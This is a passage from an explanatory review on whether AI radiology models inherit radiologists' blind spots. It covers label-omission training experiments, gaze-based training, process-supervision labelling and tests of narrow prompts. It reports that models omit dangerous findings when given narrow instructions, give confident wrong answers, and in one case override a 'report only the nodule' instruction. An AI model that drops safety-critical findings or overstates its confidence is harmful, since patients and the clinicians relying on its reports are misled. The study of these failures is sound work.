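| None | 77% | 12% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 79% | 13% | 73% | 5% |
| 20% | 75% | 12% | 69% | 4% |
| 30% | 68% | 9% | 73% | 7% |

The model found fewer enlarged hearts when 30% of mentions were deleted. Kobayashi and colleagues describe a steady decline in hit rate, but the hit rate for effusion recovered at the highest level of deletion. With a variant of the training method designed to tolerate unreliable labels, the hit rate for effusion did decline steadily, from 76% to 63%.

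These models seem to have developed a higher threshold for reporting disease rather than become much worse at telling it from normal tissue. For enlarged hearts, as deletions rise from none to 30%, sensitivity (d′) calculated from the table falls only from 1.9 to 1.8, while the threshold (C) doubles from 0.22 to 0.44. For effusion with the variant method, d′ stays at about 2.2 and C rises from 0.42 to 0.77. Many radiologists reading digital X-rays showed the same pattern after finding a first abnormality, though presumably for different reasons.

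Kobayashi and colleagues also trained three models to imitate real reports from two hospital systems, without deleting anything from the reports. The models had already learned to read chest X-rays, and imitation made their wording more like a radiologist's. But it lowered their hit rate for effusion, atelectasis and enlarged hearts in all six comparisons, from 68–87% to about 63–66%. One of the three was Myronenko and colleagues' reasoning model. On one hospital's X-rays, its hit rate fell from 87% to 63% and its false alarm rate from 20% to 5%, so d′ stayed at almost exactly 2.0. But for MedGemma on the CheXpert images, d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.5, so imitation also made the model worse at discriminating there.

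This second experiment cannot show that omissions caused the losses, because the researchers had no complete reports for comparison. They suggest that imitation may also suppress findings simply because those findings are rare. Imitation did not reduce detection in every case. One model's hit rate for a wider list of 14 findings rose from 60% to 66% on the CheXpert images.

Kooklan's results support the idea that a model can learn to recognise findings from incomplete reports. Overall, an image model trained on labels from the reports agreed with the knee specialists about as well as the reports did, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.896 against 0.892 for the reports. For excess fluid, which the reports often left out or denied, the model did much better than the reports (0.957 against 0.820). For torn cruciate ligaments, which the reports almost always described, it did worse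 (0.912 against 0.996).

The two studies are consistent if omissions in the training reports mostly affect the model's threshold for reporting a finding, which the area under the ROC curve does not reflect. A model could correctly rank knees with excess fluid above those without it, yet omit the fluid from its written reports as often as the training reports did. But Kooklan had only 58 scans with specialist labels and calls the results exploratory.

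Random deletion also imitates human misses poorly. If radiologists forget to mention one effusion in five at random, the training data still contain many similar effusions with correct labels. But if radiologists nearly always miss nodules behind the collarbone, the data contain hardly any correctly labelled nodules there, and the model might never learn to recognise one.

Kobayashi and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters. Their training method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent, and corrects for an estimate of how often the finding is actually present. When mentions were deleted at random, the method kept the hit rate for effusion at 76–77% even with 30% of them gone, but the researchers had supplied the true frequency. With real reports, it recovered no more of the omitted enlarged hearts than the ordinary method. The method assumes that omissions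 are random, but the X-rays with an omitted enlarged heart differed measurably from those with a reported one (p = 0.016).

None of these studies started with known perceptual misses. A direct test would be to train one model on images with reports in which radiologists had missed particular findings, train another on the same images with corrected reports, and check whether the first model missed the same kinds of finding more often. Building on the breast cancer experiment, researchers could produce the two sets of reports by asking some radiologists to look only for nodules and others to report everything on the same scans. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that models acquire experts' perceptual misses is an inference from what is known about radiologists and from experiments on other kinds of omission.

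### What a majority vote removes

Developers often ask several experts to label the same image and keep the answer most of them give. How well this works depends on how common the miss is. Suppose five readers examine an image independently, and each has the same probability p of finding an abnormality. The probability that at least three of them find it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the developer instead keeps everything that anyone reports, the abnormality is listed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The table (author's calculation) uses two detection rates from earlier experiments: 34% for the breast mass when radiologists were looking for nodules, and 68.5% for a faint face that appeared alone.

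| Chance that one reader finds it | Majority of five find it | At least one of five finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 22% | 87% |
| 68.5% | 82% | 99.7% |

A majority vote is more likely than a single reader to find an abnormality if each reader has a better than 50% chance of finding it, and less likely if each reader's chance is below 50%. A majority of five readers would miss the breast mass 78% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three in the earlier example.

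Pooling everyone's findings also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports something on 10% of normal images, the pooled list will contain a false alarm on 41% of them, compared with less than 1% for the majority vote. The 87% is also optimistic, because real readers have similar training and may have the same instructions, so they are not independent. In the extreme case where every reader notices the same 34% of masses, five readers find no more than one does.

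A model can carry out something like a vote even if nobody combines the labels beforehand. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained chess models on games by weak players. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, and so did one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300.

The explanation is how a model chooses its moves. From imitation training, it learns roughly how often the players made each move in a given position. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays like an average of the players and cannot beat the best of them. When a setting called temperature is low, the model instead nearly always picks the most common move, so it avoids blunders that only a few players make. Zhang and colleagues proved that this amounts to a majority vote. A low temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes, and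 a third model, trained on less varied games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players.

In radiology, this means a model could be better than the radiologists who trained it at reporting findings that each of them occasionally misses, and worse at reporting findings that most of them miss. If a third of reports on a certain kind of image mention a mass, a model that always gives the most likely answer will never mention one. This may partly explain why imitation made Kobayashi and colleagues' models more cautious, since they also produced the most likely text at each point.

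### Learning where radiologists look

GazeX, a chest X-ray model released in April 2026, was trained on experts' visual search. *Seeing through experts' eyes* describes how its developers, mostly at Imperial College London, used 3,032 recordings of five radiologists who dictated their findings while a camera tracked their eyes. The recordings cover 2,616 X-rays. Several radiologists read each of 109 X-rays, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The developers used 2,442 recordings for training and kept 590 for testing.

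Whenever a radiologist mentioned an abnormality, the developers took the points the radiologist had looked at in the preceding 2.5 seconds. They grouped nearby points into clusters and marked each cluster on the X-ray, producing a short "attention video" for each finding and a longer one for the whole reading. They then trained a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on three tasks:

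- Given a written finding, predict which part of the image the radiologist looked at.
- Given attention videos paired with findings and reports, follow the radiologist's path across the image.
- Given the frames of a video in shuffled order, put them back in the right order.

GazeX learned to predict roughly where the radiologists looked. Its predicted gaze positions scored about 0.62 to 0.65 for agreement with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its attention maps had a similarity of 0.89 to those of two of the radiologists, whose maps had a similarity of 0.94 to each other. Such maps would be fairly similar anyway, because everyone looks mostly at the centre of the chest.

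The gaze training also improved the model's reports. Dropping any of the three tasks lowered its accuracy, and the largest losses came from dropping the tasks about the path and the order. But the developers scored these reports against the original hospital reports, so a finding that GazeX correctly described but the hospital's radiologist had left out would count as an error.

In another comparison, which bears more directly on misses, the developers treated the findings that most of the radiologists had reported as correct, and counted how many of these GazeX and each radiologist had found. Three of the radiologists found slightly more than GazeX did, and a fourth radiologist found fewer. In one case, GazeX reported an abnormal area behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had mentioned. The developers conclude that it can catch findings that individual experts overlook.

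This is a real benefit, and one would expect it from a model that combines the habits of several people. But the reference was the same radiologists' majority report, so the comparison could not reveal findings that most of them had missed. Even the area behind the heart would have counted as a false alarm, since only one radiologist had reported it. The developers also acknowledge that their test data lacked rare diseases and that they have not measured whether GazeX changes how often radiologists miss findings.

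It is hard to tell whether GazeX also learned when to stop searching, because its developers discarded any gaze that did not come shortly before a spoken finding. When a radiologist studies a shadow for several seconds and says nothing about it, that gaze is normally lost from the training data, even though it is the best available sign of a decision error. The time spent searching after the last finding is lost too. The remaining data mostly show the order in which radiologists looked at things they went on to report.

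The developers did notice that GazeX had picked up one habit from the radiologists, who often expressed uncertainty when they dictated their findings. The model learned to express it in the same way. This habit concerns how radiologists describe an image rather than how they search it, but it shows that GazeX learned more from them than which diseases were present.

*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (Dayanandan and Lall, 2025) proposes copying the procedure doctors are taught instead of what they do in practice. Medical students learn to check a chest X-ray in a fixed order, starting with the airway and the lungs, so that they do not skip anything. A system that followed this order and showed its result for each region could, in principle, reduce inattentional blindness and search errors. Dayanandan and Lall interviewed 16 clinicians about a prototype,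 and several liked it. But none of the 16 was a radiologist, the prototype displayed existing expert annotations instead of a model's diagnoses, and the study did not measure errors.

### Reasons that follow the conclusion

Developers who want a model to reason like a radiologist need examples of radiologists' reasoning, and reports are again the easiest place to find them. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model whose developers extracted reasoning steps from clinical reports. The steps run from observations about the image to the disease they indicate. The developers also built a test with 301,000 such steps, which scores a model's reasoning partly on how completely it covers the clinical findings. If the steps come from a report, they omit any finding the radiologist left out, so a model could get full marks for completeness without mentioning that finding.

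The order of the steps may also be misleading. As Norman and colleagues found with bronchiolitis, radiologists who expect a disease report more signs of it. A model trained on these steps could also learn to settle on a disease early and then describe features to match.

Recording radiologists as they read should reduce this problem. Myronenko and colleagues asked radiologists to say everything they were thinking, including doubts and alternative diagnoses, and recommended an order for going through the image. Each case produced 7 to 12 minutes of speech. But the radiologists could edit or delete any part of a recording before submitting it, so they could remove a wrong first impression. These 100 recordings then served as style examples for the 100,000 rewritten reports, and the language model that rewrote them had the radiologist's conclusions before it wrote any "observations".

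Teaching cases are even more likely to have this problem. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,067 cases from Eurorad, an online collection that radiologists write for other doctors. Each case has several images, expert notes on each image, a summary, an explanation of the reasoning and the final diagnosis. Yao and colleagues turned the cases into multiple-choice questions, and the best models chose the right diagnosis 57% of the time. The models did better when given the experts' notes on the images, but gained little or did worse when they relied on their own.

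Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in reading the images, which is probably right. However, the experts who write teaching cases usually know the diagnosis when they choose what to point out. A note that draws attention to one faint shadow among hundreds already reveals part of the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the experts' knowledge of the diagnosis and not from better perception. Testing the models with notes by radiologists who did not know the diagnosis would separate the two.

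The researchers also shortened the lists of possible diagnoses to five for the test questions, and had a language model remove references to the deleted options from the experts' explanations. This makes sense for a multiple-choice test, but if developers prepared training data this way, they would remove the passages where an expert considers a possibility and explains why it is wrong.

### Labels that end at the first wrong step

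Process supervision might correct some of these errors if the people who grade the steps notice them. When Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a large set of step labels for mathematics, they told labellers to stop grading a solution once they reached a wrong step. They did this to keep the work affordable and to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision, since the only extra information in the process labels was the location of the first mistake.

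The rule affected most of the data. Lightman and colleagues wanted labels on solutions that could fool their reward model, so they mainly chose wrong-answer solutions that the model rated highly. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the labels, 87% of solutions had a wrong answer. Labellers normally stopped partway through these, leaving any later steps unlabelled. The convention spread to other projects, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes it as the usual practice.

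In mathematics, this loses fairly little, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Once someone has made a mistake in the second line, the rest of the calculation may be worthless. Observations about an image are much more independent. Suppose a model writes the following about a chest X-ray:

1. There is a nodule in the left lung. (Correct)
2. The heart is a normal size. (Wrong, because it is enlarged)
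3. The ribs are intact. (Wrong, because one is broken)

A labeller following the rule would mark the first step as correct and the second as wrong, then stop, so the label would not show that the third step was also wrong. A reward model trained on such data can still score steps after an error, but the data include no human judgements of those steps. The model also cannot learn from the data how many errors a typical trace contains, or how to recognise that a model has recovered from a mistake and produced a true statement.

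Not every project follows this rule. In one example from *LeanPRM*, where a computer checks each step of a proof, two successive steps are both labelled "incorrect". People also disagree about omissions, even in mathematics. LeanPRM labels a step wrong if the solution does not justify it, whereas ProcessBench, a widely used test, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. As training went on, the LeanPRM model increasingly flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did. Its developers think the difference in conventions explains most of this, but they have not tested that explanation.

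Labelling every step would still not deal with a finding that is missing from the trace, and the usual way of scoring a whole solution, multiplying the step scores, could even favour leaving it out. Suppose the X-ray also shows a faint second nodule. Three steps that each score 0.95 give a total of 0.86. If the model adds a fourth step reporting the nodule, and the reward model scores that step at 0.80, the total falls to 0.69, so the system would choose the shorter trace. Using the lowest step score instead of the product, which Lightman and colleagues also tried, leads to the same choice.

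Because the maths problems had known answers, Lightman and colleagues could also find mistakes that their labellers might have missed. If a convincing solution had a wrong answer, they knew it contained an error, and they gave the labellers the correct answer to help them find it. In radiology, if the "correct answer" is a report by a radiologist who missed a nodule, a reasoning trace that misses the same nodule would appear to be right, and nobody would select it for closer inspection.

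Lightman and colleagues also kept testing their labellers during the project and removed those whose work declined. If the people setting the standard have a blind spot, these checks could lead them to remove the labellers who do not share it.

### Training on what happened later

Developers can avoid copying experts' judgements by training a model on what later happened to the patient. For instance, they can label a breast X-ray according to whether a biopsy found cancer, instead of whether a radiologist thought it looked suspicious. The model can then use any feature of the image that predicts cancer, including features that radiologists overlook or have learned to ignore.

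Doctors usually grade the severity of knee arthritis on X-rays by a standard set of features, but these grades leave much of patients' pain unexplained, especially among Black patients. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than the grade a doctor would give. Its predictions explained more of the difference in pain between Black patients and others than the standard grades did. The X-rays apparently contained information about pain that the grading system did not capture.

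Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the "outcome" comes from a report. Many systems for training medical models reward them for agreeing with findings extracted from the original report, so the rewards repeat the report's omissions.

Biopsies have a less obvious form of the same weakness, because doctors usually order one only after someone has noticed something. Suppose radiologists notice 70 of 100 cancers, and biopsies confirm all 70. If developers label everyone who did not have a biopsy as healthy, they will mislabel all 30 missed cancers. The biopsies correct false alarms, but not misses. Following every patient for several years would reveal many of the missed cancers, but some may not have been visible on the first image, and a model should not learn to report tumours that an image does not show.

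Other outcomes are less closely related to what the image shows. Knee pain depends on factors such as sleep, mood and other illnesses as well as the state of the joint, so a model that predicts pain well may not be measuring joint damage. Many findings that a radiologist should report, such as a small effusion, may never lead to a recorded outcome.

Outcomes also don't show how a model reached its answer. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment with small models, those trained on an answer key did noticeably worse than those trained on a large process reward model's rating of the whole solution. This was probably because the answer key gave credit to solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A biopsy result has the same limitation, since it can confirm that a patient had cancer but not that the model based its answer on the tumour.

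## Tests of whether models make the same errors

Researchers can also test a trained model without access to its training data. As psychologists do with people, they change the instructions or the image and compare the answers. These tests can show whether a model leaves out the same kinds of finding as a radiologist, but they are much weaker evidence of why it does so.

### A request about one nodule

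Most of the radiologists who had to mark lung nodules missed a large breast cancer in the same scan. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow request has a similar effect on AI models.

Shin compares each model with itself. Let R(open) be 1 if the model reports a dangerous finding when asked to report everything, and 0 if it does not. Let R(task) be the same score when the model has a narrower task. The "inattentional gap" for that case is:

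R(open) − R(task)

The average covers only cases in which R(open) is 1, because if a model cannot report a finding under any instruction, its failure to report it cannot be attributed to the task. In one test with images, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported an added star in 19 of 24 images when asked to describe everything. When asked to count ribs, it reported the star in only 12 of those 19, so its gap was 7/19, or 37%.

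In the main experiment, the models read short written descriptions of scans. Shin paired each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the lungs and heart), to make 64 scenarios. Four models received each scenario three times, with a different instruction each time. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. Two AI judges decided whether each answer included the dangerous finding.

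| Dangerous findings reported | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The 8% for GPT-4o is probably too low. The judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they would have missed any later warning. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused test with complete answers. The two OpenAI models still reported only 19–20% of the dangerous findings, while completing the nodule work-up about 90% of the time. The scenarios also share only eight dangerous findings, so they amount to fewer than 64 independent tests. When Shin allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's original 8% was 0% to 23%.

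Models may be less likely to omit more conspicuous dangers. In 36 similar driving scenarios, with hazards such as a child entering the road, the same models reported 58–97% of the hazards when asked only about the vehicle ahead.

Shin then gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three more capable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the dangerous findings under the two narrow instructions. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, reported none, but it often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. This left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

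Claude Opus 4.8 largely resisted the effect, reporting the dangerous finding in 83–96% of cases. It still did so 96% of the time when Shin forbade it to mention other findings or safety concerns and warned that any mention would count as a failure. In one answer, it flagged "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin did not test the model's false alarm rate, which is how often it adds unnecessary warnings when a scan contains nothing dangerous.

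Answer length seems to matter too. In another test, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from none to three. With none, the models reported the dangerous finding every time. With one, they hardly ever did, and their answers shrank from an average of 1,770 characters to 189. With three, the answers grew to 1,046 characters and Haiku's reporting rate recovered to 88%, perhaps because a longer answer left room for something besides the nodule, although the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Haiku's recovery is evidence against the explanation, proposed in some theories of human misses, that questions use up a limited supply of attention, because more questions should then have caused more omissions.

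### A star on the lung

The text of these scenarios stated the dangerous finding outright, so the models did not have to see anything. Shin therefore ran a second experiment based on the gorilla in the lung. Adding either a yellow star or a faint disc over the left or right lung in 12 chest images produced four versions of each, or 48 pictures. The four original models had to count the pairs of ribs in each picture or, separately, describe everything they saw.

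| Stars reported | Counting ribs | Describing everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% |

Shin later found that two of the 12 images were duplicates of others, one was a labelled anatomical drawing and another was a photograph of X-ray equipment. Leaving these out hardly changed the results.

To check whether the models were detecting the objects, Shin also showed them images without any. When describing everything, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of these images, compared with 0–18% for the other models. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.4, so it could tell the two kinds of image apart, though not very well. When counting ribs, none of the models reported a nonexistent object. For GPT-4o, the counting task therefore reduced both hits and false alarms to zero, which could result from either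 a very strict threshold for reporting objects or a complete failure to register them.

The open instruction also gave the models some help by asking them to mention "anything unexpected or artificial". This hint resembles the list that named a breast mass for the second group of radiologists in the breast cancer study. Asking only for a description might have produced fewer reports of stars and a smaller gap.

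Because the added stars are not diseases, Shin also tried a small pilot using real chest X-rays with no added objects. One model mentioned an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but not when asked to count ribs. Shin could not measure the effect reliably, because the AI judges disagreed about real findings and some models refused to interpret the images.

Shin worked alone, and no doctor assessed the models' answers. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku, were also among the models tested, although excluding Haiku from judging its own answers made no important difference. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages describe particular systems in June 2026. The large differences between those systems are more informative because they show that a model need not behave this way.

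### Following an instruction or failing to notice

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that human inattentional blindness also begins with an instruction, such as to count basketball passes or rule out a melanoma. On this view, instructions give both people and models an attentional set, so following instructions and inattentional blindness are not competing explanations.

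This is a good argument that the omissions can cause harm, because a patient with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is in the same danger whether the model missed the finding or left it out to answer only the question asked. It is less convincing as an argument that models and people fail in the same way. Nobody told the basketball viewers to report only the number of passes, and they still denied seeing a gorilla when the researchers asked. If they had been given that instruction, their silence would not have shown whether they saw it. The 0% scores under Shin's strict instruction have this problem, because a person who noticed the pneumothorax and obeyed the instruction would also score zero.

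The focused instruction is a fairer test, since it does not forbid other findings. A radiologist who noticed a tension pneumothorax while assessing a nodule would report it immediately. But a model might still treat the request as a limit on what to write. Shin cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models complied with faulty requests, such as questions about objects that were not in the picture, even though they could identify the fault when explicitly prompted.

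By Hults and colleagues' three criteria, Shin's experiment lacks a direct measure of noticing. The models had no memory of earlier pictures, so every star was unexpected, and they could count ribs without detecting the star. But Shin did not ask them afterwards whether they had seen anything else. Even then, the answers would be hard to interpret, because a model can examine the picture again when it answers, whereas the basketball viewers could not replay the video. Researchers might do better to check whether an open model's internal activity while it counts ribs differs between pictures with a star and pictures without one.

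Shin does not claim that the mechanism is the same, and thinks the task limits what models report more than what they can detect. The written scenarios support this view. Their closest human equivalent is a radiologist who sees a second abnormality but leaves it out of the report. The experiments with stars cannot show whether the models also made something like a search error.

### Human labels for machine errors

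Researchers can also read a model's reasoning trace and classify its errors. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases, each with one image and one correct diagnosis. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The researchers then worked with cognitive psychologists to sort the models' errors into types, and illustrated each type with an example from GPT-5.

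| Type of error | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Under-detection | Missed a swelling where the tube from the left kidney enters the bladder |
| Over-detection | Reported cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Premature closure | Settled on the wrong brain disease because of one affected region |
| Findings that contradict the conclusion | Described overinflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |
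| Inattentional bias | Concentrated on the spleen and neglected signs of disease in the liver and oesophagus |
| Framing | Identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot, then reported only one |

Several of these errors look familiar from research on people, partly because Datta and colleagues adapted their categories from existing lists of radiologists' errors. They didn't count how often each type occurred. The examples show that an expert can describe a model's mistakes in human terms, but not that models and radiologists make each kind of mistake equally often or for the same reasons.

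The most instructive case is the foot, where GPT-5's final answer gave only one of two abnormalities. From that answer alone, GPT-5 would seem to have found one and missed the other, as in satisfaction of search. The trace shows that it had identified both. Datta and colleagues think it probably dropped one because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. Radiologists' reports usually leave out the kind of information this trace contains.

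Premature closure is harder to establish from a trace. In the brain case, Datta and colleagues point out that GPT-5 ended its reasoning with "no further explanations needed". But the prompt had told the model to output only a diagnosis, with no explanation, so the phrase may refer to the answer's format rather than the model's confidence.

A case of appendicitis raises a similar doubt. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that GPT-5 closed prematurely in this case, but they also describe a trace in which it debated at length between two forms of bowel obstruction, switched to Crohn's disease, and then switched back. GPT-5 apparently narrowed the possibilities too early but kept reasoning, which is closer to what the chess players did when they kept searching among moves related to their first idea.

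When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds, but its accuracy rose only from 25% to 26%. This suggests that the models' errors didn't come mainly from stopping too soon. People usually use extra time to look at the image again, whereas a model can produce more text without extracting anything new from it.

These scores are now out of date. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases in November 2025, or 57% at a higher reasoning setting, and correctly identified the appendicitis. A second version of the test has 200 cases and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. It awards the most points for confident correct answers and deducts the most for confident wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 989 out of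 a possible 2,000 points, while Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, almost matching the radiologists.

The remaining gap is partly due to the models' threshold for answering. Many models gave confident answers to cases they should have passed to a human, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. In Shin's experiments, by contrast, the models omitted findings they could report. The same model could make both errors, depending on whether the request demands an answer or discourages one. The researchers have announced a new classification of errors for this version, which would show whether the familiar types persist in newer models.

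### A diagnosis without the evidence for it

A model might also reach the right diagnosis without finding the abnormality that justifies it. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by giving 19 models multiple-choice questions at each level of image reading, from recognising the type of scan, through identifying organs and then abnormalities, to making a diagnosis.

| Correct answers | Abnormality | Diagnosis |
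|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 54% |
| OpenAI o3 | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 54% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 39% | 56% |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 59% | 52% |

Twelve of the 19 models did better on diagnosis than on abnormalities, and seven did worse. Most of the differences were small, and some may reflect how hard the questions were, since the questions at the two levels generally concerned different images. The scores do not show that a model diagnosed a particular patient correctly while failing to find that patient's disease.

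Zhou and colleagues ran a more revealing test, in which they digitally removed abnormalities from scans and checked whether models could tell. On CT scans, o3 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than guessing, yet they scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis. Random guessing should not stay below chance for long, so both models probably favoured a particular wrong answer. They may have answered according to what such scans usually contain.

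Zhou and colleagues suspect the training data are responsible. Image–report pairs often give a diagnosis without the steps that led to it, so a model may learn to link a scan's overall appearance to a disease name. Gaps in experts' written reasoning could affect a model in this way, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this by training a model on more complete reports.

The pattern also has a human counterpart in radiologists' first impressions of a mammogram, but those impressions come from the image, while a model may rely on clues unrelated to it. Yao and colleagues removed 1,254 cases from their test because groups of text-only models had answered them correctly without any pictures. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares chest X-ray models with three radiologists. One model, Gemma 4, answered 69% of the questions correctly, within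 the radiologists' range of 59–81%, so comparing accuracy alone would not show whether it had relied on the X-ray.

Models often fail when they have to find something in an image themselves. In *ABRA* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate software for viewing scans, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 at marking findings when it received them in advance, but 0.03 when it had to find them itself. The best score without help was 0.25, by Gemini 3 Flash. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which experts' text descriptions raised a model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. The experts may have known what to point out, which would exaggerate the benefit. But Yao and colleagues also examined individual reasoning steps, and of the 44 faulty ones, 34 involved misreading the images and 10 involved faulty reasoning. Models may therefore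 make many of the errors that resemble human blind spots simply because they see images poorly.

### One finding or two

Shin describes the omissions as a machine analogue of both satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness. The experiments do not test satisfaction of search, because the models always had a nodule to report alongside the dangerous finding. *ABRA* reports that models sometimes omit findings in tasks with several lesions, but they may omit a lesion because it is faint rather than because there are others.

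A test for satisfaction of search would need the matched design that Berbaum and his co-workers used with radiologists, in which the same abnormality appears once alone and once with an added nodule. Researchers would ask an open question both times, so that a narrow instruction could not cause the model to miss the abnormality. They would also need images without the abnormality, to find out whether the nodule reduced the model's sensitivity or raised its threshold for reporting. Memory of the first version would be easier to rule out with models than with radiologists, because a model can read the two versions in separate conversations.

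Researchers could also control the order of the findings, which is difficult with people. A language model writes a few characters at a time, and each part influences what comes next. Researchers could write an opening sentence about the nodule, let the model continue, and compare the result with a report the model writes from the beginning. If the opening sentence made the model leave out the other abnormality, the cause would lie in how it writes reports. If the model left out the abnormality whenever the nodule was in the image, however the report began, the cause would more likely lie in how it processes the image.

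### Inherited errors and independent ones

A model could make exactly the same errors as experts without having learned them from people. An error is inherited if the model makes it because its training material contained the experts' errors, and independent if the model would have made it anyway. A faint nodule behind the collarbone is hard for anyone to see, so radiologists could miss it, and so could a model trained on none of their errors.

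At least three different causes could make a model leave out a finding that radiologists also miss:

- **Expert data.** The reports used in training omitted the finding, and the model learned to omit it too.
- **Instruction-following training.** The model learned to keep to the question, even when it had information about something more important.
- **The model's own limits.** It could not extract the finding from the image, or had seen too few examples to recognise it.

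Shin's results point mainly to instruction-following. The text stated the dangerous finding, the models could report it, and a change of instruction alone made most of them stop. Shin suggests that companies weigh obedience and safety warnings differently during training, which could explain why Opus 4.8 behaved so differently from GPT-5. This explanation is plausible but untested, since outsiders cannot compare the companies' methods. The people who rate answers during training could still play an indirect role. If they prefer answers that stick to the question, a model could learn from their preferences to leave out warnings, even if no one overlooked anything.

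Poor image reading best explains the results from *ABRA* and from Yao and colleagues. The evidence that expert data causes errors comes from training experiments such as those by Kobayashi and colleagues, which measured omissions but not perceptual misses. The causes can also combine. For example, a model with weak evidence of an enlarged heart might mention it if asked directly, but omit it if its training reports rarely mentioned enlarged hearts or if the question was about something else.

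To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They could train some copies of a model on reports with known expert misses and others on corrected reports of the same scans. They would then train half of each group to follow instructions, and test every copy with open and narrow requests on new scans whose contents they had established independently of the original reports.

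| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Expert data | Copies trained on the flawed reports miss more, even when asked openly |
| Instruction-following training | Copies with this training omit more under narrow requests, whichever reports they learned from |
| The model's own limits | All copies miss the finding, whatever the request, and clearer images help |

Suppose that copies of a model trained on flawed reports miss 50% of breast masses when given an open-ended request, and copies trained on corrected reports miss 20%. The flawed reports would account for 30 percentage points, and the other 20 would have some other cause, probably the model's own limits. If a narrow request then raised the miss rate by 25 points in copies with instruction-following training but by only 5 in those without it, that training would account for 20 points of the increase. The effects might not simply add,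 since flawed reports could, for example, make a model more sensitive to a narrow request. The researchers would need enough scans to detect such an interaction.

The choice of scans matters as much as the training. If researchers used only faint abnormalities, every copy might miss them and researchers would learn little from the comparison. The best scans would show abnormalities that are easy to see but that radiologists miss because of habit or instructions, such as the 9-centimetre breast mass. A capable model should have little trouble detecting a mass that size. If only the copies trained on reports by radiologists who were looking for nodules missed it, they would almost certainly have learned to miss it from the radiologists.

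## Studies of people and AI systems that check reasoning

Someone who checks a model's reasoning may catch an omission, whether the model learned it from radiologists or made it independently. Process supervision relies on such checkers, and so do hospitals that ask a doctor to approve what an AI system has written. Checkers often start from a finished text, so they can make errors that the person who first searched the image cannot.

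### A sentence that does not belong

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave four written radiology reports to 90 physicians who read such reports in their work but were not radiologists. The physicians had three minutes for each report and had to list the abnormalities, grade how serious they were and suggest what to do next.

In one report, the researchers inserted a sentence between two others about the patient's bones. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a normal eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." The eye examination did not belong there either, because a scan cannot show how pupils react to light. Of the physicians who got the television quote, 33 (75%) noticed it, but only 10 (22%) of those who got the eye examination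 did. Senior doctors and trainees did not differ significantly.

The eye examination is more like the errors an AI system might make, because it sounds medical and is merely in the wrong place. However, 22% may understate how many physicians noticed it. The researchers did not ask directly whether anyone had seen something odd, so a physician who noticed the sentence but dismissed it as a harmless slip was counted as having missed it. The sentence also described a normal finding that had no bearing on treatment, and more physicians might have reported a finding that affected treatment. Still, the sentence was in plain view, and colleagues who knew to look for it found it easily.

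### When most steps are correct

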